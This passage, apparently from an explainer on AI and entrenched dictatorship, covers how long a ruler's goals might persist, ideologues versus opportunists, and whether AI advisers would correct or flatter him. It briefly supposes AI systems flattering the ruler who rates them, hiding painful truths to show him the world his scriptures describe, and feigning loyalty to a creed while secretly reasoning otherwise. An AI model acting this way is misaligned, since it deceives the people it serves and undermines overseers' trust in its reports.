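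A ruler's character would matter much more after AI had removed the other checks on his goals, because only his own willingness to reconsider could still change them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in each decade there is a 4% chance that the ruler changes his mind, a 10% chance that other people force a change, and a 40% chance that he dies and a successor changes course. His goals then have about a 52% chance of surviving the decade (0.96 × 0.90 × 0.60), and about one chance in 700 of surviving a century. Without succession, their chance of surviving a century rises to 23%. If nobody can force a change either, it rises to 66%.

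One clear advantage of a narrow opportunist over an ideologue is that his goals are less likely to outlast him. Someone who cares only about his own life has no reason to control what happens after it, so he might not bother to bind his successors. An ideologue wants his creed to outlive him, so he would have a strong reason to use AI to preserve it. The advantage is smaller if the opportunist wants to found a dynasty or be remembered as a great man. It disappears if he can live as long as he likes, because he would then have as much reason as the ideologue to make his rule permanent.

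### Would AI advisers correct a ruler or flatter him?

Dictators often get bad advice because their advisers are afraid. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist, and Mao's treatment of Peng Dehuai showed them that they could be punished for honesty. An AI adviser could measure the harvest from satellite images and would have no career or family to protect. Forethought suggests that a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid disastrous blunders that a less competent person would make alone.

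But the ruler would also decide what kind of adviser he had. Many companies train AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Althaus and co-authors note that this tends to produce flattery, because raters reward answers they like to hear. An absolute ruler could make himself the only person whose ratings counted.

One proposed remedy is to build AI that serves what a person would want if he knew more and were more like the person he wishes to be. Althaus and co-authors doubt this would work on a fanatic. They imagine a theocratic leader in 2040 who has had thousands of people tortured and executed. To correct him, an AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI trying to serve his deepest wishes might spare him that knowledge and make the world look the way his scriptures describe it. He may also sincerely wish to be more devout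 and less open to doubt.

Still, they think some fanatics might agree to learn more if somebody presented it as a test they were bound to pass, since learning more would not disprove true beliefs. But fanatics are good at fitting contrary evidence into what they already believe. An opportunist would probably welcome honest advice about plots, weapons and his own health. He would have less use for advice about justice and could turn that part of the system off.

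Good practical advice might even make a ruler's goals harder to correct. The famine helped to discredit Mao's economic ideas among his colleagues. If an AI had quietly made the communes work a little better, he could have kept them for longer. Althaus and co-authors raise a similar possibility, that a fanatic's AI might display loyalty to his creed but secretly reason from the evidence to stay competitive. He would then avoid the failures that might have shown the creed to be wrong.

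*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes a way to avoid depending on any one person's character. It argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to aligned, well-tested AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, and that this would be much better than locking in the values people hold now.

Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that such systems would converge on good values. The Forethought podcast also discussed why they might not, and whether people could recognise an AI that was better than them at philosophy. If developers threw out every moral conclusion that struck them as weird, they might lock in mediocre values.

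An ideologue could regard an AI that can change its priorities as a heretic, and an opportunist could never be sure that it would keep obeying him. Neither would be likely to install one after taking power, so people who want AI to correct their rulers would have to build it into government before then.
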